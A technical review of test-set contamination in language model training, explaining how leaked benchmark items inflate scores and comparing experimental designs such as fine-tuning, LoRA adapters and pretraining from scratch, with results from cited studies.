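# Simulated and Real Test-Set Contamination in Language Model Pretraining

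## What test-set contamination is and how it is studied

Test-set contamination is the presence of benchmark test data, verbatim or altered, in a language model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers, and the questions that developers hold back for testing form the test set. Developers report the share of these that a model answers correctly as a measure of its ability. This measure assumes that the questions are new to the model. If they were in its training data, the model may answer correctly from memory, and its score can rise without any gain in ability.

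Researchers define contamination differently. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define it as any leakage of information that gives a signal about the correct label of at least one test example. This includes paraphrases and partial copies but generally excludes a test question without its answer, which other researchers count. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes contamination from cases where developers write similar exercises or tune a model to a benchmark's answer format. These practices also raise scores, but they don't put test items in the training data. Most contamination is probably unintentional.

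### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and it starts from random weights. At each step, the network receives a batch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable.

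The learning rate sets the size of those shifts. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start and lower it towards the end. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives such a schedule in full. The learning rate stayed at 0.001 for about 20 trillion tokens and then fell to 0.00001 over the next 5 trillion. Each step used roughly 25 million tokens. The same document therefore shifts the weights by different amounts depending on when it appears in training.

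A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, accompanies the release of 380 checkpoints from six models, along with their training data and code. Anyone with such material can resume training partway through, using the original data or an altered version.

Many developers add a late training stage on selected data, often called midtraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example prompts with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces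 its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Test items can enter the training data at any of these stages.

### How test questions reach the training data

Pretraining corpora consist largely of text collected from the web, and most benchmarks are on the web too. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways benchmark content gets into training data. A crawler may pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that repeat its questions. Fine-tuning datasets may contain benchmark-like questions and answers, and some practitioners add test items deliberately to climb a leaderboard.

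Copies of a benchmark can remain in a corpus after its official file is deleted, because people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out. Some benchmarks also began as web text. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, gives the example of pages from the instruction site WikiHow, which probably appear in many crawls in their original form. Developers search their corpora for test items and remove what they find, but they can miss reworded or reformatted copies.

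### Inflation

Finding a test question in a corpus establishes that the model could have memorised it. How much the question's presence changed the score is a separate matter, and the quantity that answers it is inflation:

inflation = score of the model trained with the test items − score of the same model trained without them

Both scores are for the same test items, and "the same model" means the same architecture, training settings and other training data. Any released model has only one of the two scores. The other is counterfactual, and measuring it would require training another model. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) uses terms from medical trials, calling exposure to the test item the treatment, accuracy the outcome, and inflation the treatment effect.

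An invented example shows why inflation, the amount contamination adds to a score, cannot be measured from the released model alone. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a search of the training corpus finds 40 of them. The model answers 36 of those 40 correctly (90%) and 36 of the other 60 (60%), for a total of 72%. These results are compatible with different amounts of inflation, depending on how many of the 40 a twin model trained without them would answer correctly. If the 40 questions are widely copied online because they are old and easy, the twin might also answer 36, and inflation would be zero. If the twin would answer 24, inflation is 30 points on the leaked questions and 12 on the whole benchmark. If the leaked questions are unusually hard and the twin would answer only 12, inflation is 60 points on the leaked questions, twice the 30-point gap between the leaked questions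 and the rest.

Audits of real models therefore rely on a substitute. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, use the estimated performance gain, which is the score on the full benchmark minus the score on the items that look clean. In the invented example, this gain is 72 − 60 = 12 points, whichever of the three stories is true. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational, and that a poorly chosen search method could flag questions merely because they are easy.

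Inflation in this sense can also include some real learning, since models can improve by training on test questions. To account for this in machine translation, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, inserted a 2023 test set into the training data and also scored the models on a 2024 test set they had left out. A gain on both sets would suggest better translation, while a gain on only the 2023 set would suggest memorization. Palavalli and colleagues instead trained comparison models on data from the same source as the test set but without the test items.

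### The designs

An experimenter can create two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the test items. Existing designs vary in how closely the contaminated model resembles one that was accidentally trained on those items during pretraining.

| Design | Starting weights | Other data around the test items | Training that follows | Clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | A finished model; all weights change | None, or a small fine-tuning dataset | Usually none | The untouched model, or a twin fine-tuned on the other data only; both keep any earlier leak |
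| LoRA | A finished model with frozen weights; only small added matrices change | As in full fine-tuning | Usually none | As in full fine-tuning |
| Continued pretraining | A finished model | General text, from thousands of samples to billions of tokens | None, further general text, or fine-tuning | The starting model, or a twin given the same text without test items; both keep any earlier leak |
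| Insertion at an intermediate checkpoint | A model partway through pretraining | The original pretraining mixture | Part or all of the remaining run | The original run, continued without the insertion |
| Training from scratch | Random | The whole pretraining corpus | Depends on where the items sit in the corpus | A twin with zero copies, or questions kept out of the same run |
| Audit of a real corpus | None; the developer has already trained the model | The whole real corpus | Everything the developer did afterwards | None |

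Some studies simulate contamination by further training an already trained model on test data. In a typical case, *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) trained contaminated models on samples from OpenOrca, a public fine-tuning dataset, mixed with benchmark items that appeared one, three or five times. It trained clean models on the same number of samples from OpenOrca alone. This control matters because fine-tuning changes a model even when the data contain no test items, and a comparison with the original model would count that change as score inflation from contamination.

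LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, called adapters, which takes little enough compute to be practical for large models. Singh trained two adapters for each model and type of task, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Every task therefore has a score with exposure and a score without it, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't bias the comparison. The tasks were new, so the answers could not have come from an earlier leak, and nothing in the wording gave away which of the four options was right.

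Studies that use existing benchmarks have no such protection. Palavalli and colleagues worked with GPT-2 Large, whose pretraining data are not public, and mixed 10,000 samples of ordinary web text with their test items. They note that the starting weights may already be contaminated, which would inflate the baseline and make the experiment underestimate the effect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives the same warning about public base models. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, extend the continued-pretraining design by comparing contaminated and clean models again after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on uncontaminated data.

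Inserting test examples at an intermediate checkpoint stays closer to an ordinary pretraining run. Kocyigit and colleagues first removed test examples that already occurred in their corpus and trained a baseline model on it. They then resumed training from the model's saved checkpoints with the same settings, but replaced some of the ordinary samples with test examples. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, call this a continual pretraining experiment. The term is easily confused with continued pretraining, which usually begins after the original run has ended and its learning rate has fallen.

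Researchers who train from scratch can get their baseline in two ways. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model for each number of copies of the test set, from zero to 3,162. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) put different groups of questions into one run with different numbers of copies, and kept 10,000 questions out as a control. The second method gives several measurements from a single run, but they are valid only if training on one question does not help the model answer another. Bordt and colleagues therefore had to filter out near-duplicate questions first, which they found in all the benchmarks they used.

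An audit involves no training. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), for example, describes a way to index very large text collections so that a search can trace a benchmark item to the web page that leaked it. Exact search misses rewordings, so *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses embeddings, which are numerical representations that place texts of similar meaning close together. It applies them to a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and to all the fine-tuning data it examines. An audit is the only design in the table that examines leaks as they really happened, but it is also the only one with no clean baseline.

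### Copies, dose and training length

The number of copies of a test item is how many times it appears in the training data. If a question appears on three web pages and the model trains on the corpus twice, that counts as six copies.

The dose is the share of all training tokens that are test data. Schaeffer and colleagues count about 1.4 million tokens in the 5,000-problem test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, so ten copies contain about 14 million. Their largest model has 344 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 6.88 billion tokens, so ten copies are a dose of about 0.2%. For their smallest model, with 34 million parameters and 680 million training tokens, ten copies are a dose of about 2%.

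Dose is harder to compare between designs. If a finished model is fine-tuned on one copy of MATH and nothing else, the dose is 100% of the fine-tuning tokens but about 0.00002% of the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain a model like Olmo 3. Neither figure is very informative without the other, or without knowing when in training the test items appeared.

The Chinchilla multiple describes how long a model trained for its size. It takes its name from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The research behind it put the best use of a fixed computing budget at about 20 tokens per parameter. The multiple is the actual number of tokens divided by that optimum:

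m = D / (20 × N)

where D is the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series, trained on 2.46 trillion tokens. Its optimum would be 140 billion, which gives a multiple of about 17.5. Training on more fresh data than the optimum is called overtraining, and most recent models go far in that direction because a small model with long training is cheap to run. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model trained on about 22 trillion tokens, a multiple of roughly 157.

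Overtraining lowers the dose if the number of copies stays the same. With c copies of a test set that is L tokens long, the dose is c × L / (20 × m × N). For the 344-million-parameter model, raising the multiple from 1 to 16 reduces the ten copies of MATH from 0.2% of the data to about 0.013%. The same leaked file can therefore make up a much larger share of the training data in an experiment at a multiple of one than in a commercial model at a multiple of 100.

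### The question

The direct way to measure how much contamination inflates test scores would be to train a model of realistic size from scratch, for a realistic number of tokens, once with the leaked items and once without. Few research groups can afford that, so most evidence comes from smaller or shorter experiments. Kocyigit and colleagues describe it as an open question whether results from fine-tuning and extended pretraining carry over to contamination during pretraining itself. This raises the broader question of when a less expensive experiment gives the same answer as the full one.

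How closely simulated contamination must match real contamination depends on the use. To correct a published score, researchers need the simulation to estimate the inflation accurately in points. To decide whether verbatim copies do more harm than paraphrases, they only need it to rank the two correctly. For testing contamination detectors, the size of the inflation may hardly matter, but the simulated leak has to leave the same traces in the model's behaviour as a real one.

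## Simulating contamination by fine-tuning a finished model

The way to obtain a contaminated model that takes the least compute is to fine-tune an existing one on the test set. In *LNE-Blocking*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card. Training took 2 hours for a benchmark of programming problems and 20 hours for one of school mathematics. Since 2023, researchers have used such models to see how far a leak can raise a score, and to test methods for detecting leaks or correcting for them.

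### The steps

The experimenter starts with a model that was supposedly not trained on the benchmark, though the evidence for this is usually indirect. Hou and colleagues used four models whose developers had reported results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and assumed that the developers had kept those problems out of the training data. They acknowledge that a developer's word doesn't guarantee this, so they added GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems released in January 2024, after Llama 2, one of the models they used.

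Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, checked more thoroughly for existing contamination. They ran three contamination detectors on 14 models and kept the 10 that passed every test on four well-known benchmarks. They also used RepliQA, a December 2024 set of questions about fictional entities, whose answers no model could have picked up elsewhere. For the four older benchmarks, the baseline would not be clean if the detectors missed contamination.

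Next, the experimenter turns each test item into a training text, which may hold the question with a bare answer or with a full worked solution. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, and in supervised fine-tuning the loss usually covers only the answer:

fine-tuning loss = −Σ log p(answer token | question and earlier answer tokens)

pretraining loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens in the text)

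The pretraining loss covers the question as well as the answer, so a model that had a test item in its pretraining data would also learn to predict the question's wording. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only to predict the answer from the question. Hou and colleagues avoided this difference by training on the test set as in pretraining.

Training then runs for one or more epochs, or full passes through the training data. Sun and colleagues raised the learning rate to a peak of 0.00001 for multiple-choice benchmarks and 0.00003 for open-ended ones, then lowered it steadily.

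Finally, the experimenter measures the score immediately after the leak, whereas the effect of a leak early in pretraining can fade over the rest of the run.

### The first simulations

Three studies from 2023 established the approach that later work followed. In one of them, *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test items. The model then scored about as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, on benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

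In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues further trained several small open models on data that included benchmark material. Scores on the leaked benchmarks rose sharply, but performance on some unrelated tasks fell. This was early evidence that simulating contamination can change more about a model than its knowledge of the test.

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, tested a new detector on a model with a known leak. The detector prompts a model to complete a dataset item word for word, given the dataset's name and the beginning of the item. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets that the detector had previously found clean. In one example, the original model completed an item with a long paraphrase about the origin of Jupiter's moons. After fine-tuning, it returned the dataset's own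 sentence, "Jupiter has twelve moons." The detector found at least one exact copy from each dataset.

Golchin and Surdeanu hold that contamination happens mainly during pretraining, so they used fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining. Their result shows that the detector can recognise items from a recent fine-tuning run. It provides little evidence on the harder question of whether the detector would recognise an item that appeared once or twice among trillions of training tokens.

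### What a LoRA adapter can change

Many simulations train a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, give the update for one weight matrix as:

W = W₀ + αBA

W₀ is the frozen original matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the strength of the change. The rank r is usually far smaller than d and k. Training adjusts the r × (d + k) numbers in A and B instead of the d × k numbers in W₀. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1% as many.

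The product BA has the same shape as W₀, so an adapter can change every entry of the matrix, but it can't change them independently. For an input x, the adapter adds αB(Ax) to the layer's output. The matrix A reduces x to r numbers, and B builds the whole change from them. With a rank of 16, the adapter can respond to at most 16 independent features of the input at that layer, a limit that full fine-tuning doesn't have. The experimenter also chooses which matrices get an adapter. Wang and Li added them only to the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, which is an advantage for contamination research.

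Wang and Li compared how much models memorize under full fine-tuning and under LoRA. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, for ten epochs on scientific papers published after GPT-2. They varied how often each text appeared in the data, then had each model generate 1,000 samples and ran a plagiarism detector on them. After full fine-tuning, copying increased with model size and with repetition. When each text appeared 20 times, more than half of the samples contained paraphrased training text. With LoRA, the rate stayed close to zero at every model size and repetition level.

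LoRA models may still learn test answers. Wang and Li started each generation from a single start token, so they measured what a model reproduces unprompted. A benchmark supplies the question, which is a much stronger cue. Wang and Li also trained both kinds of model at the same learning rate, although a rate that suits one method may not suit the other. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review, reports that LoRA is more sensitive to learning rate than full fine-tuning is, and that it shifts a model's output probabilities less.

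A fair comparison therefore needs two models that have learned their task equally well. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) made such a comparison in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, and found that LoRA still reduced memorization at similar accuracy. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave no usable comparison because its accuracy either dropped or did not change. The researchers suspected that it had already seen some or all of their medical data in pretraining.

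LoRA also tends to preserve a model's earlier abilities. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on several tasks in succession. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But LoRA learned less, with a final average accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

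*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) disputes that this trade-off is inherent to the methods. In its GPT-2 experiments, LoRA learned less and forgot less, as usual, when each method used only the learning rate at which it learned best. When the experimenters also tried lower rates, there was always a fully fine-tuned model that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. Using LoRA can therefore make a simulated leak weaker or less disruptive, but how much depends on the learning rate. None of these comparisons measured benchmark score inflation.

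### How much the scores rise

Sun and colleagues provide the broadest set of figures. They fine-tuned all the weights of 10 models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, separately on each of five benchmarks. They used two recipes for each of the 50 model-benchmark pairs. In the mild recipe, they repeated the benchmark three times, mixed it with 20,000 samples from the instruction dataset OpenOrca and trained for one epoch. In the intensive recipe, they trained on the benchmark alone for three epochs. The averages below come from their results for the individual models.

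| Benchmark | Test items | Rise in score, mild recipe: average (range), in points | Rise in score, intensive recipe: average (range), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,172 | 5.2 (0.9 to 9.6) | 11.2 (2.2 to 40.4) |
| MMLU (general knowledge, 20 subjects) | 1,000 | 6.9 (2.3 to 15.6) | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.8) |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 18.1 (4.2 to 30.2) | 29.6 (13.1 to 53.5) |
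| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 11.5 (0.8 to 37.1) | 17.7 (3.3 to 54.7) |
| RepliQA (fictional entities) | 1,000 | 26.5 (0.8 to 83.1) | 38.4 (1.9 to 92.9) |

The gains varied widely between models. On RepliQA, the mild recipe raised Yi-1.5-34B's score by 83.1 points and Falcon3-10B's by 0.8. Size doesn't explain the spread, since Llama-3.1-8B gained 53.8 points and the larger Phi-3-medium only 7.2. Gains also vary between benchmarks, partly because models start with different scores on each. Yi-1.5-34B gained 92.9 points on RepliQA under the intensive recipe, so it must have answered at most 7.1% of the questions correctly beforehand. A model that already does well on school science questions has much less room to improve.

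These figures compare each contaminated model with the untouched original, so they include everything else that fine-tuning changed. Sun and colleagues did not train a control model on the OpenOrca samples alone. They did look for side effects by measuring perplexity on an unrelated instruction dataset. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts a text better. They describe perplexity as largely unchanged, but it changed considerably in several cases. For Falcon3-10B, it fell from 7.37 to 4.38 after mild contamination with MMLU. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 9.23 to 15.06 after intensive contamination with RepliQA.

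Hou and colleagues show how a score grows with repeated exposure. For three of their models, they used LoRA adapters that Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had created to test TED, a method for estimating a contaminated model's true ability. Dong and colleagues had mixed HumanEval with ordinary code at a ratio of 1 to 1,000 and trained for 20 epochs, which produced 20 adapters with increasing contamination. Hou and colleagues divided the epochs into thirds and averaged the scores within each third.

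CodeLlama-7B solved 31.1% of the HumanEval problems before contamination. It averaged 44.7% in the first third of the epochs, 78.4% in the second and 87.0% in the last. Llama 2-7B rose from 12.8% to 86.1%. Hou and colleagues trained their own adapters for GSM8K, and Llama 3.1-8B's score on that benchmark rose from 55.5% to 99.3%. An adapter with a small fraction of a model's parameters can evidently store the answers to a benchmark of this size.

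Contaminated fine-tuning data can also include worked solutions. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean samples plus three repetitions of six mathematics and science benchmarks, with solutions written by a stronger model. The contaminated model's average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a counterpart trained on 15,000 clean samples and 61.2% for a third model trained on 1.2 million clean samples. The contaminated model thus achieved more than half of the third model's advantage over the counterpart with about 1% as much data.

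The score rose from 21.7% to 40.0% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems, but stayed at 77.5% on a set of 40 easier competition problems. Some of the improvement may be real learning, because the solutions demonstrate methods that also work on other problems.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* tested directly whether leaking some benchmark items raises accuracy on the others. Its clean run used 10,000 fine-tuning examples. The contaminated runs replaced 500 of these with duplicates of items from MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, so all the runs were equally long. Reworded duplicates raised accuracy even on MuSR items that had no duplicate in the training data. An experimenter who leaks half of a benchmark and uses the other half as the control would underestimate the inflation, because the control half improves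 too.

### The dose of a mild recipe

Sun and colleagues describe their mild recipe as "simulating contamination during pre-training, likely caused by negligence." Three copies of a benchmark are indeed a plausible number for a web corpus. The other training data are a different matter. For a benchmark with 1,000 items, such as their versions of MMLU and RepliQA, the share of test items is:

3 × 1,000 / (3 × 1,000 + 20,000) = 3,000 / 23,000 ≈ 13%

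The 13% is the test items' share of samples. Their share of tokens depends on sample length. It is also 13% if test items and instruction samples are equally long, but about 3.6% if the instruction samples are four times as long.

For comparison, suppose each item is 100 tokens long and three copies of the benchmark leak into the pretraining data of a model with 7 billion parameters. At the compute-optimal length of 140 billion tokens, the dose is 300,000 / 140,000,000,000, or about 0.0002%. Even the lower estimate for the mild recipe, 3.6%, is roughly 17,000 times as high. To match it, the pretraining corpus would have to contain about 50,000 copies of the benchmark.

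The recipes also differ from one another in ways that their names conceal:

| Recipe | Copies of each item | Test items as a share of samples | Weights trained | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, mild | 3 | 11% to 17% | All | 13.6 points higher, average of 50 pairs | Untouched model |
| Sun and colleagues, intensive | 3 | 100% | All | 21.1 points higher, average of 50 pairs | Untouched model |
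| TED adapter in Hou and colleagues, CodeLlama-7B, last third of epochs | About 14 to 20 | 0.1% | LoRA | 31.1% to 87.0% | Untouched model |
| Wang and colleagues, six benchmarks | 15, at the study's default of five epochs | 27% | All | 42.5% to 53.3% | Twin with 15,000 clean samples |

Both recipes of Sun and colleagues expose the model to each item three times, but the intensive one produced a larger rise in all 50 pairs. The difference must come from the surrounding data and the spacing of the repetitions, which are also the features that distinguish fine-tuning from pretraining. The TED adapters' share of test items is more than 100 times smaller than the mild recipe's, yet their scores rose much further, after many more copies. The TED and Sun recipes also used different models and benchmarks, so the table can't separate the effect of the number of copies from that of the share of test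 items, but it does show that "mild" doesn't mean a fixed amount of contamination.

The mild recipe better simulates a different kind of accident. A developer assembling a small instruction dataset could easily include a benchmark three times without noticing, and might release the model soon after training on it. The dose, the timing and the number of copies would then all be realistic. There is no comparable support for using the recipe to simulate a leak in pretraining, and Sun and colleagues did not train a model from scratch to check it.

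### Where the simulations are useful

When researchers contaminate a model by fine-tuning it, they can test a method for correcting contamination by comparing the corrected scores with the model's clean score. They can't do this with a released model whose training history is unknown. Hou and colleagues propose blocking the model's most probable first tokens so that it can't simply recite a memorized answer. On the most contaminated versions of CodeLlama-7B, their corrected scores differed from the clean score by an average of 4.5 points, compared with 13.7 points for TED, another correction method. Good results on fine-tuned models still don't show whether a correction method or a detector works on fainter memories from pretraining.

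Sun and colleagues used their 50 pairs to judge 20 methods of altering a benchmark so that memorized answers no longer help, such as rewording the questions or translating them. They checked how many questions on the altered benchmark kept the same outcome, right or wrong, after a model had trained on the original. On the unaltered TruthfulQA, 79.4% kept their outcome under the mild recipe and 68.7% under the intensive one. The best methods that preserved the meaning of the questions raised these figures only to 83.4% and 74.2%. None of the meaning-preserving methods was significantly better than no alteration on every one of the five benchmarks. Methods that did well under one recipe generally did well under the other, which is some evidence that a simulation can rank methods correctly even when its inflation figures are wrong, although both recipes are forms of fine-tuning.

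Simulation also works on models so large that few research groups could pretrain them even once. A developer who wants to cheat can fine-tune a finished model on the benchmark shortly before release. The intensive recipe reproduces exactly that procedure, so its results apply to this kind of contamination without extrapolation.

Hou and colleagues used LoRA because they had limited computing resources, and they plan to repeat the work with full fine-tuning. They acknowledge that much real contamination arises in pretraining, and that imitating it might require training a model from scratch on a large corpus containing test data, which they call "prohibitively expensive."

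## Training from scratch with test questions in the corpus

Some researchers add test questions to a corpus and pretrain a model on it. The questions are mixed with ordinary web text, as they would be after a real leak, and the researchers know how many copies the model saw. Such runs are expensive, so most of the models have had fewer than 2 billion parameters.

### The first experiments

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, pretrained BERT models on English Wikipedia mixed with copies of labelled task data. BERT learns by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next one, and it needs fine-tuning before it can do a task such as judging whether a review is positive. Magar and Schwartz therefore distinguished memorization, which is storing an example, from exploitation, which is using the stored example to score higher on the task. A model can memorize an example without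 exploiting it. Exploitation increased with model size and with the number of copies.

These experiments contaminated the corpus far more heavily than a typical web leak would. In one, the corpus consisted of 60 million tokens of Wikipedia and 100 copies of the task data. In another, task data made up a tenth of the corpus.

In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment on GPT-2, which predicts the next token as current models do. They trained a 124-million-parameter version on 3.3 billion tokens. They added only the text of the test items to one corpus, and added the evaluation prompt and correct answer as well to another. They trained the model on each corpus three times with different random seeds, and the table gives the average results when the leaked text appears once in the corpus.

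| Benchmark | Measure | Clean | Text only | Text, prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of short texts) | Accuracy, % | 48.34 | 54.89 | 51.02 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Accuracy, % | 22.87 | 23.03 | 23.13 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | F1, word overlap with the answer | 9.07 | 9.78 | 11.45 |
| CNN and Daily Mail (summaries) | ROUGE-1, word overlap with the reference | 24.76 | 26.84 | 28.80 |

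Including the answer with the text raised scores more than including the text alone on reading comprehension and summaries. The other two rows are much less informative. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and all three versions did worse than that. SST-2 has two labels, and Jiang and colleagues found that the clean model scored about 44% with each of ten prompts. About 44% of the texts in the dataset are negative, so the model may have answered "negative" almost every time. The text-only version scored between 44.5% and 57.6% depending on the prompt, a wider spread than the 6.5 points that contamination added.

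Jiang and colleagues then varied the number of copies from 0 to 20. On SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD, scores rose at first and began to fall at around 10 copies, and at 20 some were below the clean baseline. They call this pattern U-shaped, though it is an inverted U. Word overlap on the summaries kept rising, while an automatic rating of their quality rose and then fell. On a fifth dataset, AG News, contamination gave no significant improvement, possibly because its news articles were already in the corpus.

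A partial repeat of the experiment used a 774-million-parameter model and 19.8 billion tokens, with 60 copies making up the same share of the corpus as 10 copies did in the smaller one. ROUGE-1 rose from 27.47 to 28.43, a gain of 0.96, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.33 between seeds for the clean small model. Later, larger experiments found that scores keep rising with the number of copies until they approach the maximum. The decline may therefore have occurred because the models could barely do the tasks, though nobody has tested this directly.

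Developers often argue that contamination did not affect a model's scores because the model scores about the same on "clean" and "dirty" test items, sorted by how much of their text overlaps with the training corpus. Jiang and colleagues tested this argument on the model that had trained on all the SQuAD questions with answers, sorting the questions with a rule from the Llama 2 developers. The model's F1 score was 9.92 on the clean group and 10.21 on the dirty group, a difference of only 0.3, although contamination had inflated its score by 2.4 points compared with its clean twin.

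The sorting evidently didn't account for the inserted copies, since it produced the same groups for both models. A developer who searched the contaminated corpus would have flagged every question. But the example does show that when a search misses a leak, scores on the supposedly clean questions are inflated too, and comparing the groups hides most of the effect.

### Copies and model size

Bordt and colleagues trained larger models, up to 1.6 billion parameters, and measured the effect of repetition more precisely. They used the GPT-3 architecture, a filtered web corpus and seven multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Easy, Social-I-QA, WinoGrande, PiQA, BoolQ, MMLU and HellaSwag. They mixed the questions and divided them into groups of 2,000 to 10,000, each with the same mix of benchmarks. They added each group to the corpus 4, 12, 36 or 144 times and held out 10,000 questions. They inserted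 the questions individually at random positions, in exactly the form used for testing. The model assigns a probability to each answer option as a continuation of the text, and the most probable option counts as its choice.

The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained for the compute-optimal length. The 36-copy column takes its label from the method description, but it is labeled 32 in the original results.

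| Parameters | Holdout | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies of the test questions raised the score by 5.9 points for the smallest model and by about 15.6 points for each of the two largest. At 144 copies, the order reversed, and the smallest model gained 54 points while the largest gained 43, because all four models scored close to 100% and the larger ones had started from a higher clean score.

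Training tokens also increase from row to row, because larger models need more data to reach the compute-optimal length. Bordt and colleagues separated the effect of model size from that of the amount of training data by training models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens. Four copies of the test questions added 5 points for the 124-million-parameter model and 20 for the 1.6-billion-parameter one. For the larger model, 7 billion tokens is less than a quarter of the compute-optimal amount.

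These effects come from very small amounts of test data. For the 774-million-parameter model, one copy of 10,000 questions is about 0.5 million tokens out of 15.5 billion, or 0.003%. Four copies, about 0.013%, raised the score by more than 15 points. Sun and colleagues obtained a similar average rise, 13.6 points, with three copies in their mild fine-tuning recipe, where test items made up more than a tenth of the samples. The models and benchmarks differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Even so, the pretraining result shows that a tiny share of the data can affect scores when training is short for the model's size.

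The effect of a single copy is harder to measure. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the four-copy results that one copy could add up to 3 points under compute-optimal training. In preliminary runs, they often saw differences of 1 or 2 points, which were within their margin of error, so they left single copies out of the main experiment.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested single copies in larger models. Its eight core models are open, use the Llama 3 architecture, and cover every combination of size (1 or 8 billion parameters), training length (100 or 500 billion tokens) and version (standard or "perturbed"). The perturbed models trained on the same corpus as the standard ones, but with test questions, book passages, biographies and chat logs inserted. The insertions, including repeats, total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the shorter corpus and 0.016% of the longer one.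 For most datasets, items were randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

This gives two controls, because the researchers can compare a perturbed model with its standard twin and inserted items with items that had no copies. Wei and colleagues first removed 7,540 documents that already contained the longer inserted texts and discarded short test items that occurred verbatim in the corpus. Bordt and colleagues left their corpus as it was, so their results measure the effect of additional copies. Some BoolQ, MMLU and ARC-Easy questions overlapped heavily with the web text, though usually in fewer than ten places.

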